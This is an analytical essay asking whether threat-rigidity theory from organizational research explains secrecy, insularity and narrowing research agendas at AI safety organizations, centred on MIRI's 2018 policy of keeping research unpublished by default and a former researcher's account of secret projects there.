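# Secrecy, insularity and narrow research agendas in AI safety organizations: is threat-rigidity the explanation?

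## MIRI and the organizations around it

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work on the worst outcomes, including human extinction, began outside universities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organizations to do this work. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, and in 2023 it shifted much of its effort to warning governments and the public. Critics, several of them inside the field, have complained that AI safety organizations rely on a closed group of people and pursue too few ideas.

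Threat-rigidity, a theory from organizational research, might connect these habits. According to this theory, people, groups and organizations under threat tend to restrict information, concentrate control and rely on well-learned responses. This may explain what AI safety organizations did, or simpler explanations may be better.

### Alignment, capabilities and existential risk

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The MIRI report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as ensuring that advanced systems have goals compatible with humanity's survival, and says that nobody in the field knows how to do this.

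Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. In practice it is hard to separate from safety research, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and more worth building. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a questionnaire for safety researchers about their own projects, with a question on how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. A researcher who cannot answer that question has some reason to hesitate before publishing.

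An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of damage so great that humanity never recovers its prospects. MIRI is concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says it expects extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. Other alarmed experts give lower or less settled estimates. The same document quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who once suggested 10% over twenty years as a reasonable number to give governments and in April 2024 put the risk above 50%.

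MIRI's president, Nate Soares, acts on this belief in his private life. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. The sense of threat at MIRI is explicit, although it concerns a danger to everyone and not to MIRI in particular.

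### Who does the work

The AI safety field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that it employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Most of the technical organizations in the analysis had ten people or fewer. These totals are rough because McAleese found the organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Readers replied that the list missed Chinese institutes and university researchers who do safety work without using the label, and a reader at a Cambridge institute with a broad remit thought its staff estimate was too high.

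Nonprofits such as MIRI, Redwood Research and Apollo Research do donor-funded research. METR, another nonprofit, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. The companies that build those models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams, which have better access to the models but less freedom to talk about them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish from around 2022, as they began to commercialize their products. A former OpenAI employee told the reporter that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and commented mostly on how findings would look. This secrecy has an obvious commercial cause, so it is weak evidence for any explanation based on threat. MIRI is a better test case, partly because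 it has no such product to protect.

Universities came to AI safety late. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, but David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Newcomers now often enter through training programmes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians into the field and points them to two such programmes, MATS and SPAR, which pair beginners with mentors for a first project.

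The money comes largely from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a given sum does the most good. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. MIRI has depended on it too. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry lists grants to MIRI by July 2022 of over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

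LessWrong is a web forum that grew out of essays by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many alignment researchers publish there first, and some publish nowhere else. Discussion is quick and detailed. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors who have won the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment research is not enough to qualify. However, *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discuss AI risk, found that their attention shifted from theoretical dangers toward demonstrated ones as the technology advanced, although the older worry about extinction remained.

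### MIRI's changes of direction

By MIRI's own account, with a few details from elsewhere, its history runs as follows:

- 2000: Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July.
- About 2003: Yudkowsky has come to see that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turns most of its research to it.
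- 2006–2012: Community-building. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI lead to LessWrong, and the institute runs an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.
- 2013: The institute takes its present name and concentrates on foundational mathematics relevant to alignment. It holds workshops and pays for groups elsewhere in the world to run their own.
- 2017: Its leaders come to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They add a programme with much more engineering in it, most of which stays unpublished.
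- 2020: They lose confidence that existing lines of research, their own or other people's, will succeed in time, and start looking for alternatives.
- 2023: After ChatGPT sets off a wide public discussion of extinction risk, MIRI shifts much of its work to policy and communication. A programme on technical AI governance follows in 2024.

MIRI reversed its founding purpose within about three years and has changed its main activity several times since, so it does not look rigid at first. But this history is MIRI's own account, and people tend to remember their organization's changes of direction as reasoned. MIRI could also have changed its activities while its way of making decisions, or the people making them, stayed the same.

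The mathematical research that MIRI pursued from 2013 and later left behind has since become rare. It belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealized agent should reason and choose. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those are shares of a changing total, and the figures for years with fewer than fifty papers are unstable, so the number of such papers may have fallen much less steeply. Still, McAleese lists MIRI's technical research as closed in 2024, with ten staff, and lists MIRI again among the advocacy groups, with five. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) names seven research organizations for mathematicians, and MIRI is not among them. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* mentions alignment papers as work that donations used to fund, and presents the governance team's work and a book for the general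 public as more recent results.

### What needs explaining

Secrecy, as MIRI practised it from 2018, means keeping research results from outsiders. Insularity means relying on a closed circle for recruits, ideas and judgments of quality. Agenda narrowing means pursuing fewer research approaches over time, or putting a growing share of effort into a few of them.

Under the threat-rigidity explanation, secrecy, insularity and narrow research agendas arise because people who feel endangered listen to fewer sources, leave decisions to fewer people and keep to the work they know. The idea comes from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), who based it on a review of earlier studies of individuals, groups and organizations.

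There are three rival explanations. The researchers may have kept quiet because they feared their results would help someone build dangerous AI sooner, which would be an information hazard (a risk of harm from spreading true information). The organizations may resemble each other because they depend on grants from a few like-minded donors. Or the field may be young, with too few people and too little history for wide recruitment, settled standards or a broad range of speculative research.

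More than one of these explanations could be true, since they explain different things. Fear of spreading dangerous information explains secrecy well but hardly explains hiring among friends. Funding could explain why research agendas narrowed, but it gives MIRI no clear motive to hide its results. Threat-rigidity is appealing because it seems to explain all three patterns, but that is also a reason to distrust it, because almost any secrecy or insularity can look like fear in hindsight.

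The right response to MIRI's secrecy depends on which explanation is correct. If MIRI withheld results that would have sped up the development of dangerous systems, pressure to publish would do harm, and critics could at most ask it to separate dangerous results from safe ones more carefully. If the silence was a reaction to stress, people inside MIRI are badly placed to notice it, and the remedy is outside reviewers and colleagues who can disagree without being penalized. If the cause was a funding problem, more donors would help, and if it was youth, the main remedy would be time.

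People have proposed remedies that assume a reason for the secrecy without establishing it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which described the field's close-knit networks and a risk of intellectual monoculture. The paper proposes a code of conduct that includes mandatory public sharing of research artifacts, which is sensible if the problem is insularity but reckless if some of the artifacts are dangerous. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a community post, instead calls for a single central organization, "open on the inside, closed to the outside", where the best researchers could share secrets with one another. It complains that MIRI never fully became one.

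A reaction to threat is not automatically a mistake, either. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* summarizes the 1981 paper as arguing that falling back on a familiar response can be exactly right when conditions change gradually, but is dangerous when they change radically and old lessons no longer apply.

Nobody appears to have explicitly applied threat-rigidity to AI safety organizations. Using this general theory to explain the behavior of MIRI or any other safety organization is therefore a hypothesis, not an established finding. A few writers have made related points. *Leading teams through adversity*, a talk from a February 2025 effective altruism conference, warned leaders in a crisis against extrapolating from whatever worked for them before, which is close to the idea of a well-learned response. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that the AI-risk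 community around LessWrong has kept basically the same strategy for a long time, and that its members may need to attend to their own emotions before they can see the problem clearly. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* applies a different psychological theory of threat to AI safety, Kim Witte's Extended Parallel Process Model. According to that model, frightening messages lead to constructive action only when people believe both that the danger is serious and that they can do something about it. The essay uses the model to ask why fear so often fails to produce regulation, and does not discuss the conduct of safety organizations.

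Scholars have often applied threat-rigidity loosely, even in the fields where it is popular. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work on the theory and found that researchers had not kept to its assumptions and core arguments. It asked future researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigid responses, and under what conditions.

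## Threat-rigidity: the theory and how to recognize a case

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's 1981 theory is more specific than the everyday observation that people get defensive under pressure, so an AI safety organization can be secretive, cliquish or stubborn without fitting the theory.

### From threat to rigid response

In threat-rigidity theory, a threat is an external event or circumstance in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests (Amabile and Conti, 1999, *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*). By this definition, a charity is under threat if its director wrongly believes that its main donor is about to leave, but not if the donor really is about to leave and nobody there suspects it.

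Suppose the director does believe it. Under the theory, two changes follow. The first is information restriction, in which staff attend to fewer things and use fewer channels. The director checks the bank balance every morning and stops opening reports from the regional offices. The second is constriction of control, in which decisions move into fewer hands, usually at the top. Managers who used to spend their own budgets now need the director's signature. With less news coming in and fewer people able to act on it, the charity will probably fall back on its well-learned response, the one it has practised most, perhaps repeating the Christmas appeal that rescued it ten years ago. Staw and colleagues called the whole change in an organization a "mechanistic shift", and it usually includes saving money as well.

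The Christmas appeal may be the right choice if donors behave roughly as they did ten years ago, because the charity gains by concentrating on a method that works, and a long consultation would only delay it. But if donors have changed their habits completely, the appeal fails, and the charity is slow to find out why because it has stopped listening to the people who could have explained. According to Psych Safety, Staw and colleagues said that rigidity increases both an organization's potential to survive and its potential to die out. Advanced AI is a very clear example of radical change, so rigidity at MIRI would at least be a worrying sign.

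According to the same Psych Safety summary, Staw and colleagues expected a group to rally round its leader and play down dissent when its members blame the threat on something outside and believe they can win. When members blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, the theory predicts that cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens, dissent appears and control loosens. MIRI's leaders lost confidence in existing research in 2020. On the 1981 account, a group in that position should become more quarrelsome and less tightly run, unless its members think that another route, such as policy, could still work. Tighter control at MIRI after 2020 would therefore not automatically support the theory.

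The 1981 paper is also relevant to the complaint that AI safety is a circle of friends. In his theory of groupthink, Irving Janis attributed poor group decisions largely to the closeness of the group. Staw and colleagues pointed out that every case Janis used also involved an external threat, and they cited an experiment in which greater cohesion did not worsen decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. If threat causes the poor decisions, close friendships among researchers are not enough to show that their judgment has suffered.

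Staw and colleagues based their account of individuals on stress experiments, largely from the 1940s and 1950s, their account of groups on research into cohesion and conformity, and their account of organizations on studies of crisis and retrenchment. They acknowledged that these literatures used overlapping but not identical ideas of threat and control, which made their own conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. The step from a person to an organization is the hardest to justify, because an organization of fifty can assign some people to an emergency while others keep paying attention to other information, which is harder for a frightened person to do alone.

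### What later tests found

Contract negotiations are a convenient test because they put people's pay at risk on a known timetable. *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes* (Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs, 1995) found that unionized teachers held more similar attitudes toward pay, benefits and school administration during the year of their district's negotiations than teachers surveyed a year before or after. This fits the expected pressure toward uniformity and suggests that opinions spread out again once the bargaining ends. However, negotiations also give everyone the same subject to talk about and probably the same union bulletins to read, which could bring opinions closer together even without a threat.

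Amabile and Conti happened to survey a large American electronics company, with over 30,000 employees, in January 1993, about four months before its chairman announced a restructuring that would cut 12–15% of the workforce. They surveyed it again in July 1994 (when the cuts had reached about 60% of the target), December 1994 (as the cuts finished) and May 1995. In total, 754 employees filled in a questionnaire on their working conditions, 455 of them before the announcement. Each survey used a different random sample, partly because the company insisted on anonymity. The average scores below are on a scale from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true).

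| What employees rated | Before cuts | During | At the end | Five months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of the work | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Freedom in how to work | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Encouragement from the organization | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| Support within the work group | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |
| Organizational obstacles | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |

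Conditions worsened during the cuts and then mostly improved. By the last survey, productivity had recovered, but creativity was still significantly below its starting level. Company records showed a similar decline. Invention disclosures, the reports that employees file on possible new inventions, fell by 24% between the year the cuts began and the year they ended. The number of employees fell by 15%, so disclosures per employee fell by roughly a tenth. Patent applications fell by only 12%, but they take a long time to prepare, so a drop would show up later.

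Expected cuts and the break-up of work groups predicted lower creativity, but cuts a department had already been through did not. The result for expected cuts is relevant to people who worry about a disaster that has not happened, although all three measures together explained only about 4% of the variation in creativity.

Amabile and Conti's results fit threat-rigidity, but they did not test how it works. They did not measure whether managers took in less information or whether decisions moved up the hierarchy, leaving both questions to future research. An employee told them that people "don't take risks because of the ramifications", which sounds like ordinary caution about keeping a job. Amabile and Conti also warned that they had studied only one company and had identified relationships, not causes.

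Prospect theory, a well-known account of decisions under risk, predicts that people facing a loss will take more risks, not fewer, so other researchers have asked which threats make organizations rigid. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational actions in response to threats and opportunities*, tested threat-rigidity and prospect theory together by separating the kinds of threat each concerns. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, explain that threat-rigidity is about losing control, while prospect theory is about losing tangible resources such as money. Managers' perceptions of the two kinds of threat correlate at only .50 to .56, so a manager can see an event as a danger to the budget without feeling any loss of control.

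Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that threats affected organizations' actions as earlier work had predicted, but opportunities did not. Their distinction between likely losses and reduced control is useful here. A safety organization that loses a grant knows what it has lost and can calculate how long its money will last. One that expects superintelligence faces a danger it can neither predict nor do much to stop. The second case is closer to the studies behind the 1981 model, which George and colleagues note described surroundings too chaotic for an organization to control.

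### Evidence against the theory

Some experiments have found the opposite of rigidity. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) reports that under stress, both leaders and ordinary members of small groups became more receptive to information from others. The change in leaders conflicts with the theory's prediction that control narrows under threat. By contrast, *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. People who felt threatened held on more firmly to their initial views and processed information with more bias than people who felt challenged. Stress may therefore make people more open or more closed depending on whether they feel able to cope with it.

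Recent work on individuals also goes against the theory. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, built a virtual world in which the threat was part of the decision task and not just a distraction from it. Participants under threat learned more slowly and scored lower, but they were less likely to keep repeating a choice and chased short-term rewards more. In another experiment, participants under threat responded more strongly to feedback but also relied more on their current beliefs, which seems somewhat closer to rigidity.

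Whole firms can also become more inventive when they face an obvious threat to their existence. Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied the entire carburetor industry over twenty years, including its response to a technology that threatened to replace carburetors. They found an unexpected burst of innovation, which they call a "last gasp". Carburetor makers had a product to defend and customers who could leave, so the finding may not apply to a nonprofit.

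In the doctoral dissertation *Threat Rigidity*, Martins (2017) observed that researchers cite the theory far more often than they test it, and that the few tests have given mixed results. Martins argued that most studies measure what organizations do, while the theory is about how people under threat think. The link between the two may be weak.

DeBode and colleagues reached a similar judgment in their 2025 review in the *Journal of Management*. They criticized researchers for neglecting the theory's assumptions and found that the theory had developed little in four decades. They called for methods that follow rigidity over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. Given this record, a sense of threat is weak evidence that an organization will become rigid. Anyone applying the theory to AI safety has to show separately that an organization is rigid, and then show that the threat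 caused it.

### Five marks of a true case

De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, warns that no simple "litmus test" can settle whether threat-rigidity or a rival theory is right, partly because outsiders can rarely see an organization restricting the information it uses. De Schryver recommends looking at what people in the organization actually say and do. The theory and the studies above suggest five things to look for:

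1. People in the organization perceive a threat to the organization itself before its behavior changes.
2. The organization takes in less information from outside.
3. Control over decisions moves upward.
4. The organization reverts to a familiar response.
5. The change eases when the threat does.

The order of events matters because rigidity can come before a threat. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Managerial autism*, studied five young, fast-growing Australian firms around the time of the global financial crisis. They concluded that rigid management was a cause of stress as well as a consequence of crisis. If a safety organization had one dominant leader and few outside contacts from its first year, a threat in its fifteenth year does not explain those traits.

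Taking in less information is easy to confuse with secrecy. An organization that stops publishing withholds information from outsiders, but its researchers may still read everything outsiders write. Evidence of information restriction would be that the organization consults fewer outside experts, invites fewer visitors, drops external reviews or stops answering serious criticism. Secrecy can indirectly cause some of this, since outsiders can't correct a paper they have never seen, but the organization may have chosen secrecy deliberately.

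Control can move upward only if people lower down held some of it before the threat, so the useful comparison is between who chose projects, approved publications and hired people before the threat and who did so afterwards. De Schryver associates threat-rigidity with acts of domination, in which one person can tell the others what to do, and contrasts these with decisions made by consensus. A new rule from the top is some evidence that control has moved upward, but it is weaker evidence if the staff had discussed the rule at length and mostly agreed with it.

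Martins points out that the 1981 paper uses one name for two kinds of familiar response: continuing what the organization was already doing, and returning to something it used to do. Either could count as rigidity, but the organization must have known the response well before the threat appeared. Otherwise almost any decision could pass as a retreat to old habits. Starting a kind of work the organization has never done is roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts, even if the organization does it in a panic.

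While a threat persists, it is hard to check whether the change would ease once the threat passed. The teachers' attitudes were less alike a year after bargaining, and conditions at the electronics company mostly improved after the cuts, but people who fear superintelligence have had no such relief. We can instead compare organizations at the same moment. If fear of extinction makes organizations rigid, those whose leaders expect it soon should be more closed than those whose leaders think it unlikely, provided they are similar in size and age and depend on similar donors. Even after a threat passes, recovery may be slow, as it was for creativity at the electronics company.

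Some of these marks matter more than others. If nobody perceived a threat, the theory does not apply. If outside information kept flowing in and decision-making did not become more centralized, the theory's two main mechanisms are missing, and some other cause is more likely. If the rigidity has not eased, that is weaker evidence against the theory, at least while the threat continues.

### Does a danger to humanity count as a threat to the organization?

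Threat-rigidity theory concerns harm to an organization's own vital interests, such as its money, reputation or survival. MIRI's staff fear human extinction, a danger to everyone, and it is not obvious that this counts as a threat in the theory's sense.

There are decent arguments that the theory applies to the threat of extinction. Extinction would kill MIRI's employees and end the organization. De Schryver also reads the 1981 paper broadly, as covering any situation that feels threatening and not only threats to survival. And researchers already use the theory where the danger falls largely on other people. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede, 2009) applies it to emergency response, where large and unfamiliar disasters require flexibility. The paper suggests that training and system design can reduce rigidity, which implies that people whose job is to protect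 others can still become rigid.

But emergency workers face more than a danger to the public. They have minutes or hours to act, and they may be hurt or blamed if they fail. A cancer charity is a better comparison. Cancer kills millions of people, but it would be odd to say that it permanently threatens the charity, which exists because of the disease. News of more cancer may even bring the charity more donations. Similarly, alarm about AI has been good for AI safety organizations in some ways. McAleese estimates that the field's staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and MIRI found a much larger audience after ChatGPT appeared. If every danger an organization works on counted as a threat to it, fire brigades and famine charities would always be under threat, and the theory could not explain why any of them changed when it did.

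The charity would be under threat if it learned that its main treatment did not work, or that it had two years to find a cure and no promising candidates. Its ability to do what it exists to do is surely one of its vital interests. MIRI had comparable news at least twice. In 2017 its leaders came to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and in 2020 they lost confidence in the available research. A change with a known date, either in how soon the danger seemed or in how likely MIRI's work was to prevent it, can meet the first mark, but a general belief that AI could cause extinction does not, because MIRI had held some version of that belief for years.

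Even so, meeting this criterion is weak evidence about the cause of MIRI's secrecy. A researcher who decides that dangerous AI is only a few years away has more reason to feel threatened and more reason to worry about publishing something that would help build it. Both motives would appear at the same time, and either could lead to a decision to stop publishing. Telling them apart requires checking whether the organization also stopped listening to outsiders and moved decisions up to its leaders, since a fear of spreading dangerous results gives it much less reason to do either.

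### What each explanation predicts

The most useful observations are those that one explanation leads us to expect and another does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-rigidity | After a new threat, the organization listens to fewer outsiders, centralizes decisions and returns to familiar work. | It seeks more outside advice or tries unfamiliar work. |
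| Dangerous information | The organization withholds results that could help capabilities research and publishes harmless ones. | It withholds results that nobody could misuse. |
| Funding | Research agendas and hiring follow donors' preferences and change when the donors do. | Organizations with very different donors narrow in the same way. |
| Youth of the field | Circles are small and approaches few at first, and both widen as the field grows. | Recruitment or research narrows as the field grows. |

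## Secrecy: MIRI's 2018 policy of not publishing by default

On Thanksgiving 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous AI research, in a field where people routinely post their papers online. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would show other researchers what such a policy does. The policy's effects have turned out to be difficult to judge, since outsiders can't see the work it covers.

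People who complain about MIRI's secrecy may mean any of three things. MIRI withheld results from outsiders. A former researcher says it also hid some projects from its own staff. And it may have stopped listening to outsiders, which is information restriction in the threat-rigidity sense. Withholding results and hiding projects are relevant to the theory only if they leave decision-makers with less information.

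One comment on the announcement is an example of the feedback MIRI stood to lose by withholding results. After Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" for two different things: finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, and an agent's reshaping of its surroundings to suit its preferences. MIRI's researchers were trying to clear up confusion about this kind of concept. Nobody outside MIRI could have made a similar comment on its unpublished work.

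Hiding work from colleagues may be worse. An organization without outside reviewers depends on its own staff to find mistakes, and they can't find mistakes in a project they aren't allowed to ask about. Secrecy also makes it harder to settle disagreements on their merits, because someone who thinks a project is going wrong can't show it to an outside expert and may only be able to appeal to somebody senior.

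### What MIRI announced, and why

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, published the announcement under his own name but said that other staff had written parts of it. Under the new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the normal practice of nonprofit research groups, which publish unless they have a reason not to.

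Much of the research was an attempt at what Soares called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians had incoherent ideas about it, but students today can avoid their mistakes because later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out better concepts. MIRI hoped to do something similar for the idea of aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen task. Its newest projects involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, and Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

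His reasons for the policy come down to five:

| Reason | Argument | Would it apply if nobody felt threatened? |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | MIRI has little time to reduce existential risk. | No |
| Half-formed ideas | Outsiders would gain little from early, confused work. | Yes |
| Focus | Researchers get further when they don't have to explain or defend their intuitions. | Yes |
| Help to capabilities research | An insight about alignment might help someone build more powerful AI. | Only if they still thought AI dangerous |
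| Freer thinking | Researchers avoid ideas that might be unsafe to publish. | Only if they still thought AI dangerous |

Haste fits threat-rigidity best. Soares wrote that many people at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress", and the situations the theory describes often involve time pressure. But papers take months to write, so being in a hurry is also an ordinary reason to stop writing them.

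The argument about half-formed ideas has nothing to do with threat. Soares compared MIRI's work to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who understood much about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of detailed pages to convey it. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same understanding in a few equations. On this view, most scientists can skip the notes and wait for the equations. The comparison is awkward for MIRI, though, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday, as Soares said. If Faraday had kept his work private, he would have had to find the equations himself, and MIRI was betting that its small staff could do both Faraday's work and Maxwell's.

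Soares did not consider focus a major reason on its own, but he noted that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, and that start-up founders say they benefit from working out of public view. This persuaded Ben Pace, who commented on Bensinger's post. Pace cited the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone with giving him confidence in his own ability. People choose to concentrate for many reasons, so focus need not be a symptom of threat-rigidity, even though threat-rigidity also narrows attention. Grothendieck, for example, was not under any particular threat.

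The argument about capabilities research rests on how hard it is to predict what an insight will lead to. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, to show how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and if MIRI's results were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up dangerous work. It might take MIRI years to find out which kind of result it had.

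This worry is weaker if human-level AI is close. Soares wrote that if existing methods were about to produce such AI, MIRI's abstract results would probably come too late to influence how anyone built it. He supported secrecy anyway because people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AI was very close. MIRI's leaders had come to believe in 2017 that AI might arrive soon. That belief strengthened the argument from haste but weakened the argument about capabilities.

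MIRI's argument that secrecy allows freer thinking is evidence against threat-rigidity. According to Soares, researchers who expected to publish avoided whole areas of thought because they hadn't had time to check whether an idea there might be dangerous. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long process. Researchers said they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely. These are self-reports, and Soares didn't compare what people produced in open and closed rooms. But the intention was to consider more ideas, which is the opposite of what people do under threat-rigidity.

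Soares wrote that it was "not unreasonable to be anxious" about helping capabilities research, and that the policy was useful even when such worries later seemed "paranoid or silly", because staff could share an idea with one another before judging its safety. He also warned that he was trying to convey what he believed, not necessarily why he believed it. His list is therefore good evidence of how MIRI justified the policy, but weaker evidence of what caused it. The announcement was also a recruitment advertisement, which gave him a reason to sound confident.

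### The costs, and why MIRI could afford them

Soares listed the policy's expected costs and called them substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and to judge them by working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- Visitors and outside researchers would give MIRI less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
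- Keeping research private would bring social costs and extra administration.

He said MIRI would try hard to make up for some of the damage to recruitment and that he wasn't very worried about slowing down other people's research, but that MIRI would probably have to accept the other drawbacks in full. He acknowledged a real loss to the few outsiders working on the same problems, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

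Readers on LessWrong gave examples of some of these costs. A doctoral student planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew. Another reader worried that people who might join MIRI in five years would be unable to prepare by reading its current work, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe. Pace broadly supported the decision but thought it was a very bad strategy for building the field. A reader who knew about biosecurity had seen the same trade-off there: researchers avoid discussing defences in public in case they give someone ideas, and having to separate what they think about from what they can discuss makes their work harder.

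An organization that restricts information under threat should be bad at noticing the drawbacks of its own plans, but MIRI's leaders evidently noticed several drawbacks of this policy. Soares said they were the reason MIRI had not adopted it years earlier. If that is accurate, MIRI had considered them for a long time before going ahead, and did not just list them after making the decision.

His explanation of the timing is some of the best evidence against threat-rigidity. MIRI had enjoyed "significant financial success" over the previous year. Money was still a constraint, but a smaller one, so MIRI could afford to make itself less attractive to donors. It also felt less need to do outreach, since other people were now doing plenty. Organizations under threat typically cut costs and protect their income, whereas MIRI, with more money than before, adopted a policy that it expected to cost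 money. On this account, MIRI had seen the attractions of secrecy for some time and adopted it once it could afford to.

The financial news means that MIRI was not reacting to a loss of money or support, the most familiar kind of threat to a nonprofit. Its staff could still have felt threatened, since people can feel secure about next year's salaries and still fear that their work will come too late.

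### Secrecy between colleagues

The main evidence of a rule against staff asking one another about their work comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017. The announcement did not mention such a rule. In Taylor (2021), *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalled that many colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization closely connected with MIRI.) She and others were told not to ask what anyone was working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their own projects to an executive, who could introduce people doing similar work.

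Taylor left about seventeen months before the announcement, so the rule she describes can't be a result of the 2018 policy. It dates from when MIRI was starting its new research programme. Taylor links the secrecy to a change among MIRI's leaders, who around the time of a conference in early 2017 came to expect human-level AI sooner. She also says that MIRI discouraged her from writing a blog post about when such AI might arrive, on the grounds that open discussion among people in her circle would make it arrive sooner.

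In *Occupational Infohazards* (December 2021), Taylor identified the executive as Soares and complained more generally that staff and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was secret. This is a problem even if MIRI's fears were well founded, because a researcher who doubts that a result is dangerous can't argue the point without seeing the result, and has to trust whoever has seen it.

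Soares first replied in October 2021. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt misunderstood in several places and recalled regular miscommunications between them during her last months at MIRI. He suggested that in one case she had taken "we" to mean MIRI when he had meant humanity.

Soares gave a fuller account in reply to *Occupational Infohazards*. As he remembered it, the demand for secrecy came from researchers who wanted to do some closed work. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and general direction private, but they could not settle whether the list of participants could be private too, or whether naming one's own collaborators would be unfair to people who wanted to keep their projects hidden. Soares wanted everyone to get back to research, so he told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble".

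Taylor answered that the motive might well have come from other researchers, but that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, from the top down. She had objected to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result. She accepted that not everyone remembered such a rule, although Yudkowsky had not disputed it when the two of them discussed it.

Taylor and Soares both describe secret projects whose membership was sensitive, and both describe Soares as the person to approach. They disagree about whether staff had to go through him. An offer of help from the head of an organization can easily sound like an instruction, especially to staff who are already nervous about saying the wrong thing, so the accounts are closer than they first appear. Neither person's exact wording should carry too much weight. Taylor was writing more than four years later and corrected several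 passages in her posts after Soares and others objected, and Soares was defending his own management from memory.

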